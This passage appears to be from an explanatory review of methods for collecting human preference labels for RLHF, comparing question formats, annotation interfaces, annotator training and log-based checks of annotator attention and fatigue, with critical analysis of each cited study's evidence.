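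Their explanation for the small gap is convincing. Comparing two captions means reading both, and reading takes up most of the ten seconds. A comparison is faster only if choosing instead of scoring saves more time than is spent reading the second item. Comparing paintings is quick because people can take in a painting at a glance but then hesitate between a 6 and a 7. Comparing long texts could easily be slower than rating them on a simple scale.

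Participants agreed with each other more when they compared captions than when they rated them. Minni and colleagues converted each person's ratings into the choices they implied, and two participants agreed on 85% of these choices on average. When people directly compared captions for different pictures, they agreed on 95%, but most of those pairs were easy, with an average gap of 2.6 points on the dataset's five-point scale. Comparisons between captions for the same picture are better evidence, because participants agreed on 90% of them even though the average gap was only 1.2 points, slightly smaller than the average gap of 1.4 between the captions they had rated. Each participant answered only ten questions of each kind.

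### Why the number of pairs matters

With n options, each one can be paired with n − 1 others. Counting this way includes every pair twice, so the number of different pairs is

n(n − 1) / 2

Three options make three pairs, ten make 45 and 18 make 153, while the number of ratings grows only in proportion to the number of options. At the lawyers' median speeds, comparing every pair of three documents takes about 6 minutes and scoring the three documents takes 14. With six documents, either method takes about 29 minutes. With ten, comparing every pair takes 86 minutes and scoring takes 47.

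Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, show what this growth can mean for annotators who tire easily. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a robot that fetched objects in a kitchen. They then gave their preferences about its speed, its distance from them and how often it should announce what it was doing. Each participant used three methods, in an order that the researchers varied:

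| Method | Average time | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire with fixed levels for each setting | 4 min 10 s | All |
| Free text, spoken or typed | 6 min 16 s | All |
| Pairwise comparisons | 30 min (time limit) | About 41 of 153 |

At 44 seconds each, the full set of comparisons would have taken almost two hours. Participants also reported less workload with free text than with comparisons on every component of the NASA-TLX. Free text took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding.

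A language model turned the free text, which averaged 73 words, into rules such as keeping a greater distance when approaching the user's side. Participants and three occupational therapists generally approved of the rules. But Shankar and colleagues did not test the resulting robot behaviour against what the other two methods would have produced, partly because no participant finished the comparisons. The experiment shows that free text was less work than the comparisons, but not which method best captured people's preferences.

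Asking about every pair also takes an unusually large number of comparisons. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, a program can assume that they prefer A to C and skip that question. Sorting 18 options this way takes at most 59 comparisons. Shankar and colleagues chose a method without this assumption because preferences can depend on combinations of features. A user might like a fast robot and a silent robot but be startled by one that is both. Even 59 comparisons would take 43 minutes at the participants' pace, so free text would still be much quicker.

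### Comparing groups instead of pairs

The same formula can help the developer when annotators rank outputs, because a program can extract 45 comparisons from one ranking of ten. A choice between two groups of outputs has a similar effect, since it applies to many pairs.

*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing groups of short clips of a simulated robot. The tool arranges the clips in a circular chart, with similar clips next to each other. The annotator selects two groups, removes any clips that don't belong and marks the better group. The tool then turns the choice into training pairs. If one group has five clips and the other has three, there are 15 possible pairs, but the tool uses only five, enough for every clip to appear at least once. When the researchers tried using all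 the pairs, the robot often got stuck in mediocre behaviour.

Ten people with experience in reinforcement learning spent 21 minutes giving feedback with this tool and 21 minutes with ordinary pairwise comparisons. The robot, a one-legged hopper, had to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. In seven of the ten sessions, group comparison produced the better-performing robot. The average reward was 1,043 with group comparison and 648 with pairwise comparison. Kompatscher and colleagues rightly do not claim statistical significance. If the two tools were equally good, group comparison would still win at least seven of ten sessions about 17% of the time.

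Participants produced 87% more preference pairs with the group tool, and a slightly smaller share were wrong (10.8% against 12.8%). The extra pairs are less valuable than the same number of separate decisions, because one careless choice about a group mislabels several pairs at once. In simulations where every method got the same number of pairs, group comparisons selected by an algorithm did worse than ordinary ones. Results were better when the simulated annotator chose the groups, but that annotator knew the true rewards, so a real person might choose less well.

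The experts rated the group tool as more efficient and the pairwise tool as easier to use. One expert who did very well with both called the group tool "more cognitively demanding". The group tool changes both the question and the display, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Other interfaces keep the pairwise question and change only how it is displayed. The group tool also suits clips that people can take in quickly, and an annotator could hardly use it to compare two groups of five long legal documents. The researchers recommend showing fewer than 200 clips at a time.

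### Asking which features matter

Another way to get more information from each comparison is to ask for the reason. If someone prefers a green mushroom with a pleasant smell to a red one with no smell, the choice alone doesn't show whether colour or smell decided it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 36 crowdworkers and invented mushrooms that varied in six features, including colour, shape and smell. Twelve only compared mushrooms, another twelve also compared them feature by feature, and the last twelve did both and described in words which features mattered.

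The method treats any feature an annotator doesn't mention as irrelevant to the choice. If an annotator mentions only colour, the program can swap the other five features between the two mushrooms and keep the same label. Those five features can be swapped in 31 combinations, so one answer can produce up to 31 additional training pairs. If the annotator mentions both colour and smell, four features remain and the maximum is 15. This helps explain why the method had its biggest advantage when few features mattered. But an annotator who forgets to mention a relevant feature can create many false labels.

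Reward models trained on the fullest answers learned to identify the best mushroom from fewer examples than those trained on plain comparisons. The effect on annotators is less clear. Those who answered feature by feature took longer than those who only compared, and found it harder to describe their preferences. Those who also wrote descriptions did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than the comparison-only group, even though they had the most to do. With only twelve people in each group, this could be due to chance, so the study doesn't rule out that writing descriptions adds time or frustration.

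Peng and colleagues also told participants which preferences to express. The crowdworkers learned a scoring rule, used it to calculate how tasty each mushroom was supposed to be and answered accordingly, so they knew exactly which features mattered. People judging two poems, or two answers about a medical worry, may not know why they prefer one, and any reasons they give may be incomplete.

### Whether the question causes the disagreement

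In early work on training language models to follow instructions, annotators rated overall quality from 1 to 7 as well as ranking answers, but most later projects kept only the choice between two answers. White and colleagues (2023) used ratings instead in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, where people judged each clip of an agent's behaviour on its own and the program learned from the ratings. One advantage of ratings is that an annotator can mark two clips as equally bad, while a forced choice between them shows only which is less bad.

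Developers often justify asking annotators to compare answers by saying that people agree more when they compare than when they rate. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course and 720 prompts, each with two chatbot answers. For each prompt, two annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, saw both answers together and chose the better one or stated no preference.

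Agreement was about the same for ratings and comparisons. The weighted kappa was 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons that included how much better the chosen answer was. When the researchers used only the direction of the preference, the figures were 0.38 for ratings and 0.40 for comparisons. They found no evidence that comparing was easier or less ambiguous than rating.

Changing the question changed the labels. The preference implied by an annotator's ratings matched that person's direct choice only 60% of the time. Most of the mismatches involved a tie or "no preference" in one version, and outright reversals made up 12% of the total. Annotators also strongly disagreed on mostly different items under the two questions. The overlap between the two sets of items was 0.25, where 1 would mean the sets were identical and chance would give roughly 0.1 to 0.15.

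Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual item, and that the two questions may measure different things. Two limitations weaken their evidence. Each item had only two annotators, so one mistake can make an easy item look disputed. They also did not ask anyone the same question twice, so we can't tell how much the labels would have changed if the question had stayed the same. A 60% match between answers to two different questions would be unsurprising if annotators repeat their own choices only 70% of the time, but it would show that the question makes a large difference if they repeat them 95% of the time.

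The study suggests that combining ratings and comparisons into a single dataset does little to improve overall agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.45 for the combined data and 0.44 for comparisons alone.

### Which question to buy

The best choice depends on how many outputs the buyer has, how long each takes to read and what the labels are for. None of these experiments tested all the options on the same material, and most used small samples.

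| Question | Better buy when | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | There are only a few outputs per prompt, and the buyer needs an order but no reasons | 51 lawyers; 5 people judging paintings; 8 judging captions |
| Single rating | There are many outputs, reading takes most of the time, or the buyer needs to know whether an output is good enough | 33 students, with similar agreement for both forms; 8 people judging captions |
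| Rubric | The buyer needs to know what went wrong, and a trial shows that the criteria separate good outputs from bad ones | 51 lawyers, whose rubrics mostly failed to separate them |
| Group comparison | Outputs are short clips that fall into natural groups, and annotators have time to learn the tool | 10 experts |
| Comparison with reasons | A few known features decide the choice, and annotators can name them | 36 crowdworkers, 12 per version |
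| Free text | One person is setting preferences for personal use, and answering many questions would be tiring | 10 adults with paralysis |

For experts, the differences in cost are large. Yang and colleagues valued some of their lawyers' time at $125 an hour and some at $1,000. At the lower rate, a comparison costs about $4 and a rubric score about $10. At the higher rate, they cost $32 and $79. Market rates may differ, but the ratio between the two costs depends only on how long each task takes. A lawyer's written reasons might be worth the extra money if they reveal a mistake that would not show up in a simple choice.

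A buyer can learn more from a small trial than from any of these averages. The same annotators should judge the same outputs using both forms of the question, on different days. The trial should repeat some items and include some pairs in which the shorter output is better.

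## Experiments that change the screen, the instructions or the training

A developer can also keep the question the same and change what annotators see, or what they learn before they start. In an early attempt, *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons* (Gooding, Werner and Cărbune, 2023), Google researchers worked with six in-house annotators whose job was to pick the best of five summaries of an article. The researchers asked them what was wrong with the screen they had used for six months, then built a new one with more readable text and a highlighter that marked a selected word everywhere it appeared in the article and the summaries.

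Average agreement between annotators (Cohen's kappa) fell from 0.59 with the old screen to 0.46 with the new one. But the researchers had also changed the task, letting annotators rank as many of the best summaries as they liked instead of picking one. The annotators were also new to the screen, and their kappa was higher, at 0.52, on the last 100 items. The pilot therefore can't show whether the highlighter helped or hurt.

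It does show the risk of relying on annotators' opinions of a tool. All of them wrote that the highlighter was useful, yet one never used it. Gooding and colleagues suspect employees may have felt they had to praise their employer's new tool. Later experiments kept the task the same and measured the labels.

### Splitting answers into claims

Comparing two long answers means remembering what each one said and working out where they differ. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *DxHF*, built a screen that does part of this work for the annotator. It prepares each pair of answers in three steps:

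1. GPT-4, a language model, splits every sentence into claims that each contain one piece of information. A sentence about an actor who has also written and directed two short films and is developing a first feature becomes four claims.
2. A smaller model scores how relevant each claim is to the user's conversation, from 0 to 1. The screen shows less relevant claims in paler grey.
3. The program looks for claims in the two answers with similar meanings and draws a line between them. GPT-4 labels each line with a keyword.

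Annotators see the two lists of claims side by side, with the original answers next to them. Pointing at a claim highlights the matching claims in the other list. Annotators can also sort the claims by relevance, or hide the lists and read only the full text.

Shi and colleagues tested DxHF with 160 crowdworkers. Each worker chose the more helpful answer in five comparisons on a plain screen and five with DxHF, and the researchers varied which interface came first. They measured accuracy as agreement with HH-RLHF, a public set of preference data that the AI company Anthropic collected from crowdworkers.

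Participants were 61.6% accurate with the plain screen and 66.3% with DxHF, or about one more match in every 21 comparisons. Each comparison took an average of 18 seconds longer with DxHF. The accuracy gain is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but a p-value of that size is consistent with a true gain of anywhere from almost nothing to about nine percentage points.

The gain was larger, at 6.4 points, among the 138 participants who remained after the researchers excluded people who gave the top rating for certainty. If the researchers removed whole participants rather than single answers, the other 22 must have done about 6 points worse with DxHF. Those 22 made only 110 comparisons on each screen, so this could easily be chance. Still, some participants complained that the extra information was distracting when the comparison was simple.

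Shi and colleagues then ran an ablation study, which removes one part of a system at a time to see what that part contributes. Thirty-six new participants made three comparisons with each of three versions:

| Version | Accuracy | Average usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Full DxHF | 66.7% | 4.31 |
| No links between claims | 65.7% | 3.94 |
| No fading of less relevant claims | about 63% | 3.81 |

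Each accuracy figure comes from 108 answers, so the full version beat the one without links by one answer and the one without fading by about four. The usefulness ratings differed by more than chance would explain, but people liking a feature is weak evidence that it improves their labels, as the highlighter showed. The study didn't include a plain screen, so we can't tell from it whether fading or links alone would beat ordinary text.

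### What the simulation got right

Before recruiting anyone, Shi and colleagues had tried the idea on simulated annotators. A language model scored the helpfulness of whole answers or single claims, and the noisy-chooser formula turned the scores into choices. The researchers varied the rationality parameter β from 0 (random choices) to 10. Claims with ranking and links did best throughout. When β was below 2, even unranked claims did better than whole answers.

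The simulation correctly predicted that DxHF would help, and would help most when annotators were unsure. The prediction and the result match less closely than they seem to, because people who report being uncertain don't necessarily choose more randomly.

The simulation may also have favoured claims because its formulas add up the scores of all the claims in an answer, although the accompanying text calls the result an average. If answer A is better by 0.1, an annotator comparing whole answers at β = 1 picks it 52% of the time. If A is better by 0.1 on each of ten claims, the summed gap is 1, and the annotator picks A 73% of the time. The choice looks less random only because the scores are on a larger scale.

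The simulated annotators also gave equal weight to every claim they considered. The researchers point out that real people focus on some comparisons and skip others, which is why they ran the study with people. The simulation didn't model time either, so it couldn't predict the extra 18 seconds. It also couldn't reproduce one participant's concern that someone who studies the claims may never read the text as a whole. Shi and colleagues accept that DxHF is a poor fit for judging tone, style or coherence.

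### A better screen or more labels

A developer who wants more accurate labels could keep the plain screen and pay three people to judge each comparison. If each is right with probability p = 0.616 and their errors are independent, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.671

Adding two ordinary labels therefore gives about the same accuracy as using DxHF (67.1% against 66.3%). DxHF adds 18 seconds to a judgement, while the extra labels require two more judgements, so DxHF takes less time if an ordinary label takes more than 9 seconds. Almost any comparison of long answers takes longer than that, and Shi and colleagues excluded participants who answered in under 10 seconds. For a comparison that normally takes a minute, one label with DxHF takes 78 seconds and three ordinary labels take 180. Running the language model would add a little to the cost of DxHF.

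Developers often prefer to spend extra money on new comparisons instead of repeated ones. According to Gooding and colleagues, this is why an influential 2020 OpenAI project on summaries collected about one label per item. The information in a label grows roughly with the square of how far its accuracy is above chance, which is 11.6 points for the plain screen and 16.3 for DxHF. A DxHF label therefore carries almost as much information as two plain-screen labels, and the extra time is worthwhile if a plain-screen label takes more than about 19 seconds.

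The majority-vote option gets worse if annotators make the same mistakes. Suppose each annotator has a 90% chance of being right on 53% of comparisons, but only a 30% chance on the other 47%, where a fluent but wrong answer misleads most people. Single labels are then about 62% accurate overall, as in the study. A majority of three is right 97% of the time on the easy comparisons but only 22% of the time on the misleading ones, so overall accuracy is still about 62% despite the two extra labels.

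Some evidence suggests that errors do lean in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic in the two datasets they examined. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the errors had cancelled out, the averages would have stayed roughly the same.

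A small rise in agreement from taking a majority vote is not a sign that annotators share errors. In the OpenAI summary project, annotators agreed with one another 72% of the time, and taking the majority of three raised agreement only to 77%. Independent errors could produce nearly the same result. If each annotator were right 83% of the time, two of them would agree 72% of the time, and one would agree with the majority of three others 78% of the time.

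A better screen can reduce shared errors that come from annotators missing the same detail, but it can also create new ones. Everyone who uses DxHF sees the same claims faded by the same model, so a mistake in the relevance scores could mislead all of them. Showing the full text next to the claims limits this risk only if annotators read it.

The reference labels in HH-RLHF are another source of doubt, because crowdworkers chose them too. Gooding and colleagues note that Anthropic found poor average agreement between its own researchers and the crowdworkers. If 20% of the reference labels were wrong, independently of the participants' mistakes, the measured accuracies of 61.6% and 66.3% would correspond to true accuracies of about 69% and 77%, so the study would understate the benefit of DxHF.

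If DxHF leads participants to make the same errors as the original crowdworkers, the study could overstate how much it improves accuracy. For example, DxHF might lead people to favour answers that make more claims, and the original crowdworkers might have favoured answers that contained more facts. Participants would then match the reference more often without judging any better. Shi and colleagues reduced one such risk by leaving out pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words. The study with 160 people also used only ten different comparisons, so a single wrong reference label could move either accuracy figure by several points.

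### Pointing out details and checking attention

Annotators who judge robot videos face a similar problem, because a robot arm can knock over a can while the viewer is looking at its grip. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) first interviewed 12 people who had compared 36 pairs of such videos. The interviewees struggled to decide what mattered before they had seen what the robot could do, missed small details, and got bored, with one calling the work "incredibly tedious".

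In response, the researchers built FARPLS, a screen that measures 11 features of each video, including collisions, path length and estimated power use. Buttons let the annotator jump to key moments in both videos, such as a collision or the point where the arm releases a can. A chart shows how each video's most unusual feature compares with the rest of the dataset.

The program also chooses the order of the comparisons. It sorts the videos into groups with similar features and begins with pairs from groups the annotator hasn't seen, so that they learn the range of behaviour early. It then picks pairs using a score based on how familiar the annotator is with that kind of pair, how similar the videos are and how much other annotators disagreed about them. It also tries to give every pair about the same number of labels.

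After the first 15 pairs, and then after every ten, the program repeats an earlier pair. If the annotator gives the same answer, the program shows a message praising their care. If not, it shows one suggesting a break.

In the main experiment, 42 people each compared 105 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving a can, plus ten repeats. Half used FARPLS, and the other half used a plain screen with the videos and a progress bar.

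| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% |
| Total labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Mental demand (1–7) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| Ease of forming criteria (1–7) | 4.67 | 5.62 |
| Boredom (1–7) | 4.95 | 4.19 |
| Feeling that the work was rewarding (1–7) | 3.48 | 4.71 |

With FARPLS, self-consistency rose from 79% to 89%, but the task took 39% more time. If every answer has the same independent chance of departing from the person's usual choice, FARPLS would have halved these departures, from 12% of answers to 6%.

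Participants did not report more mental demand, despite having more to look at. With 21 people per group and a single question about workload, the study could have missed a modest increase. The evidence on boredom is also weaker than it looks. Lyu and colleagues report p = 0.042 from a one-sided test, which checks for a difference in one direction only, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.08.

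People can become more consistent without judging better. FARPLS draws attention to the same features each time a pair appears, which makes it easier to repeat an answer whether or not those features matter. Its messages also made it clear that the program was checking for carelessness, and people using the plain screen got no such messages. The early repeats were probably easier with FARPLS too, because the program started with videos that looked different from one another. Lyu and colleagues didn't test the order, the displays and the messages separately, or train a reward model on the labels.

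The interviews do suggest that the displays gave people information they would have missed. In the plain-screen group, 18 of 21 participants hadn't considered power use and 14 hadn't considered contact force, while everyone had noticed collisions. Yet the two groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they might have overlooked important details (4.0 and 3.9 out of 7), so a developer can't find these gaps by asking people whether they missed anything.

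### Teaching annotators how to choose

DxHF and FARPLS show annotators more about the outputs and leave them to decide what makes one better. A developer can go further and teach annotators a rule for choosing, because the program that learns from their choices assumes they follow a particular rule, and its conclusions are false if they follow a different one.

Suppose a delivery van in a simple game loses a point for every move, gains a point for every coin and earns 50 points for reaching its destination. In clip A, the van makes three moves and collects three coins, so its score is 0, and it ends eight moves from the destination. In clip B, it makes three moves and collects no coins, so its score is −3, but it ends only two moves from the destination. The designers of most reward-learning programs assume that people choose the clip with more points so far, which is A. A person who looks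 ahead will choose B, because the van can finish with 45 points from the end of B but only 42 from the end of A. The program may then wrongly infer that the person dislikes coins.

The rule that favours B is called regret. It measures how many points the van has lost by not making the best possible moves. If the best route from the start would have earned 45 points, A has a regret of 3 and B of 0.

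In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of getting people to follow one rule or the other. All participants learned the game's point values first, so the researchers knew which clip each rule favoured.

The simplest approach was to show each clip's points or its regret on the screen, without telling people to use them. This is a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already have the reward function and wouldn't need annotators.

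Another approach was to train participants to calculate the number. They practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, and then compared 50 pairs on their own, answering a question that included the rule, such as which path had "the highest score so far". In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery game and then judged clips from a space game with different point values.

The simplest approach changed only the question. Instead of asking "Which path do you prefer?", the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", to encourage people to count points, or which reflected "better decision-making", to encourage them to consider regret.

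| Change | Intended rule | People with the change | Choices that fit the rule: control group | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on screen | Points so far | 39 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Numbers on screen | Regret | 43 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | Points so far | 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | Points so far | 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
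| Training, new game | Regret | 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Points so far | 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| New question | Regret | 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing people the numbers had a large effect, and so did training them. Rewording the question moved people ten percentage points towards counting points, but not towards regret. The training groups also got a reworded question, so part of their improvement may come from the wording. Each group's 450 to 500 answers came from only nine or ten people, so the results are less certain than the number of answers suggests.

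Participants needed about twice as long when they learned a rule, and the researchers paid them $7.50 instead of $3.75. Over 50 comparisons, that doubles the cost of each label from 7.5 to 15 cents. Over 500 comparisons, the extra $3.75 would add less than a cent per label, if the effects of the training lasted that long.

Many participants also failed checks of comprehension and attention. The researchers discarded and replaced 19 of 49 participants in the same-game training experiment and 33 of 60 in the question experiment for this reason. In the training experiment, they removed nine of 19 people from the control group but one of 11 from the group that learned regret. This uneven filtering makes the groups harder to compare.

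Teaching people about regret failed when they had to apply it in a new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning two games and a harder calculation tired the participants out. These participants rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for people who had learned to count points. They also rated themselves worse at the calculation, at 4.6 out of 7 compared with 6.0.

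Cognitive load is a reasonable explanation, but the evidence for it is limited. A difficulty of 2.4 out of 7 is low, and the comparison is with people who learned an easier rule, not with people who learned none. The control group also followed regret 73% of the time without teaching, so there was less room to improve. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, as people already seem to do, instead of asking them to calculate it.

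Reward models weren't always better when people followed the rule more closely. The program learned good behaviour less often from the choices of people trained to judge by points so far than from the control group's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trace this partly to the clips, which included too few pairs in which one van finished early. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of this kind improved the results.

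Some rewards also improved when the labels had not. The program did better with choices from people who had learned regret before the new game, though those choices fitted the rule no better than the control group's. The researchers judged these differences from graphs without a statistical test, so some may be due to chance.

### Whether training changes what people say they want

One objection to training annotators to choose in a certain way is that the developer no longer finds out what they prefer. The same-game experiment gives this some support. People who learned to count the points scored so far rated how often they agreed with the rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for regret. The points group had been told to ignore whether a van looked likely to score more later, so some of them were probably labelling against their own judgement.

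Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they changed how people expressed a preference, not the preference itself. Everyone wanted the van to score as many points as possible, and training only settled whether a choice referred to the score so far or the van's prospects. They also consider whether participants had simply learned the point values better. If so, one group's choices should have fitted both rules best, but in the main experiments each group's choices best fitted the rule the researchers had encouraged.

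*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which people compared clips of a simulated self-driving car. Instructions that changed what they believed about the car's abilities also changed which clips they preferred. If a developer leaves annotators untrained and says nothing about those abilities, each annotator has to guess, and the labels will partly reflect those guesses.

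The reply is convincing for a game, where the researchers set the goal and could check that people understood it. It is harder to apply to a question such as which of two answers about a family dispute is more helpful. Nobody knows an annotator's true goal in that case, so researchers can't check whether training changed it. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often have no settled opinion on such questions and form one on the spot. If so, there may be no underlying preference for training to preserve.

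Whether this matters depends on what the annotators are there to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles: extension, evidence and authority. If annotators extend the developer's own judgement to more cases than the developer could label, teaching them the developer's rule is part of the job. If they provide evidence about which answers are good, training should help them notice and understand things but shouldn't tell them what to conclude. If they have the authority to decide how a model should behave, for instance on behalf of the public, training them to follow the developer's rule defeats the purpose of asking them.

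Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the program instead of trying to change how people choose. In the control groups of the training and question experiments on the delivery game, 69% to 70% of choices fitted regret, while 54% to 55% fitted points so far. A program that assumed regret would therefore fit about 15 percentage points more of people's choices, without any training. Programs that count points are simpler to build, which is one reason developers still use them.

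## Records and hidden tests of annotators at work

Experiments that vary the questions or screens compare the labels people give under different conditions, but they rarely show what an annotator does between opening an item and choosing an answer. Some researchers therefore record the work, including cursor movements, timings and the order of the labels. Others hide a test in an ordinary task, for example by repeating an item or switching the answer the annotator picked.

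### Tracking what annotators read

Eye tracking shows which words a person looks at, but it requires special equipment and a visit to a laboratory. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tracked the mouse instead in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, so that they could study crowdworkers at home. Their software blurs all the text except a small area around the cursor, so annotators have to move the cursor along each line to read it. The software records how long the cursor stays on each word. The researchers ignored stops shorter than 0.16 seconds, which are too brief for reading, and stops longer than four seconds, when the annotator was probably distracted.

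To build the PreferRead dataset, researchers paid 300 crowdworkers $3 each to complete a tutorial and ten comparisons. Three people judged each of the 1,000 items, which came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. An average item had an 84-word prompt and two answers of about 136 words each.

In 54% of trials, annotators went back to a text they had already left. They re-read the answer they chose in 38% of trials and the one they rejected in 25%. Of those who re-read anything, 74% ended by reading the answer they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that this was a last check before submitting. Re-reading could also lead to the choice, if an undecided annotator re-reads one answer and ends up liking it.

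Many annotators didn't read to the end. They skipped words most often in the later parts of answers, and skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected answer and 16 in the chosen one. Stopping early is a sensible way to save time when an answer starts badly. But annotators who stop early could also choose an answer that opens well and makes a false claim in its last sentence, and the label wouldn't show that they had missed the claim.

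The researchers then compared pairs of annotators who agreed on an item with pairs who didn't.

| Average per annotator | Pairs that agreed | Pairs that disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading time per word | 0.315 seconds | 0.338 seconds |
| Moves between prompt and answers | 2.42 | 2.56 |
| Share of words read | 58% | 57% |

Re-reading was more common among annotators who agreed, while going back and forth between the two answers was more common among those who disagreed. These results seem contradictory because going back and forth is a kind of re-reading. One possible explanation is that annotators look back once to check and several times when they are hesitant.

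These are correlations, and item difficulty could explain most of them. When two answers are nearly equal, annotators take longer and disagree more, as drift-diffusion models predict, so slow reading need not cause disagreement. A developer who dismissed slow annotators might only be dismissing people who were given hard items. Re-reading may likewise correlate with agreement because careful people do more of it, or because annotators make a quick final check when one answer is clearly better. To find out whether re-reading helps, researchers would have to make a random half of annotators look at both answers again before choosing.

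The differences are also small, at about 7% for reading time. The statistical tests treat every pair of annotators as independent, although each person judged ten items and each item produced three overlapping pairs. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than the reported p-values suggest.

Annotators who all skip the end of the same answer can agree with one another and miss the same mistake, so the similar share of words read in both groups doesn't show that skipping is harmless. De Langis and colleagues suggest asking comprehension questions about the last part of each answer.

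Blurred text may also change how people read. On an ordinary screen, looking back at a sentence takes a fraction of a second, but here the annotator has to move the cursor to it. That could lead people to re-read less and skip endings, especially when they earn the same $3 however long they take. In a pilot, 20 of 68 participants commented on the mouse tracking. Eight liked it, some because the small window helped them concentrate, and seven complained that it slowed them down.

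The 54% figure may therefore not apply to ordinary screens. Differences between chosen and rejected answers are more trustworthy, because the software blurred both. The blurring doesn't seem to have ruined participants' judgement. They matched the original labels 59% of the time, close to the 63% agreement between Anthropic's own researchers and its crowdworkers.

### Signs of fatigue in the logs

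An annotator who is tired or bored may start repeating the same label. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) looked for this in the logs of three students who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. The students, all native speakers, marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to classify. This task is simpler than comparing answers, but the logs cover more than two months of work by the same people.

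Agreement among the three students fell from a kappa of 0.92 in the first main batch to 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, that means two students gave the same label about 94% of the time at first and 68% at the end. Runs of identical labels also grew longer, averaging 1.4–1.5 labels in the training batch and 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was clear for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of labelling on autopilot.

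Runs of this length can occur without any fatigue. If tweets arrive in random order and an annotator labels each one carefully, then

average run length = 1 / (1 − sum of the squared label shares)

In the finished dataset, about 43% of tweets are neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, so a careful annotator's runs of identical labels would average about 1.6 tweets. If one batch happened to contain 57% neutral, 33% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be 1.8. A change in the tweets could therefore produce the same pattern as a change in the students. Comparing the runs in each student's labels with the runs after shuffling those labels would separate the two explanations.

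Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The students' typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds to under nine, but the biggest drop came between the first and second batches, when agreement was stable. Agreement fell most sharply, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth batches, after the students had stopped getting faster. They also spent about the same time on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about.

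The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. They recommend that annotators finish each batch within a short window, such as 48 hours, or label the same items together in online sessions.

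Three students reached the same tweet within a minute of each other 901 times, so they may have been sitting together and discussing the answers. The annotation tool hid the students' labels from one another, but it couldn't stop them talking. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for a task in which the line between negative and neutral is often unclear. If the students did confer, the high agreement in the early batches overstated the quality of the labels, and the later fall in agreement partly reflects independent work. We can't tell from the logs whether they did, but the possibility is a good reason not to aim for simultaneous labelling just because it raises agreement.

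University deadlines are another possible explanation. The fifth batch coincided with the end of a teaching quarter, and the seventh ran into the end of the semester, with an average of more than 20 days between the first and last label. The students may have been busy with other work rather than tired of the tweets.

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology compared 60 pairs of short stories by language models, answering six questions about each pair. Timing logs show that their pace stayed steady throughout. Four reported no fatigue, and only one of the other three was sure that fatigue would have changed the answers.

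The seven readers' median times per pair of stories ranged from 108 to 418 seconds. To finish two 450-word stories in 108 seconds, the fastest reader would have had to read 500 words a minute, with no time left for the six questions. The researchers kept this reader's answers because they had professional experience and worked at a steady pace. They also checked how much the overall result changed when they removed each reader in turn. Removing the fastest reader changed it by two to four percentage points, about as much as removing some of the slower ones.

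That last check can find someone whose answers lean strongly one way, but not someone who answers at random. Suppose six readers prefer one kind of model's stories 56% of the time and a seventh chooses at random. Removing the seventh would change the overall figure by less than one percentage point, so that reader would pass more easily than an attentive reader with unusual taste.

Agreement between readers doesn't help much here, because two readers gave the same answer only 54% of the time. The stories may have been too similar in quality, or the readers may have valued different things. Repeating a few pairs of stories would have shown whether each reader, including the fastest, gave consistent answers.

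### Switching an annotator's choice

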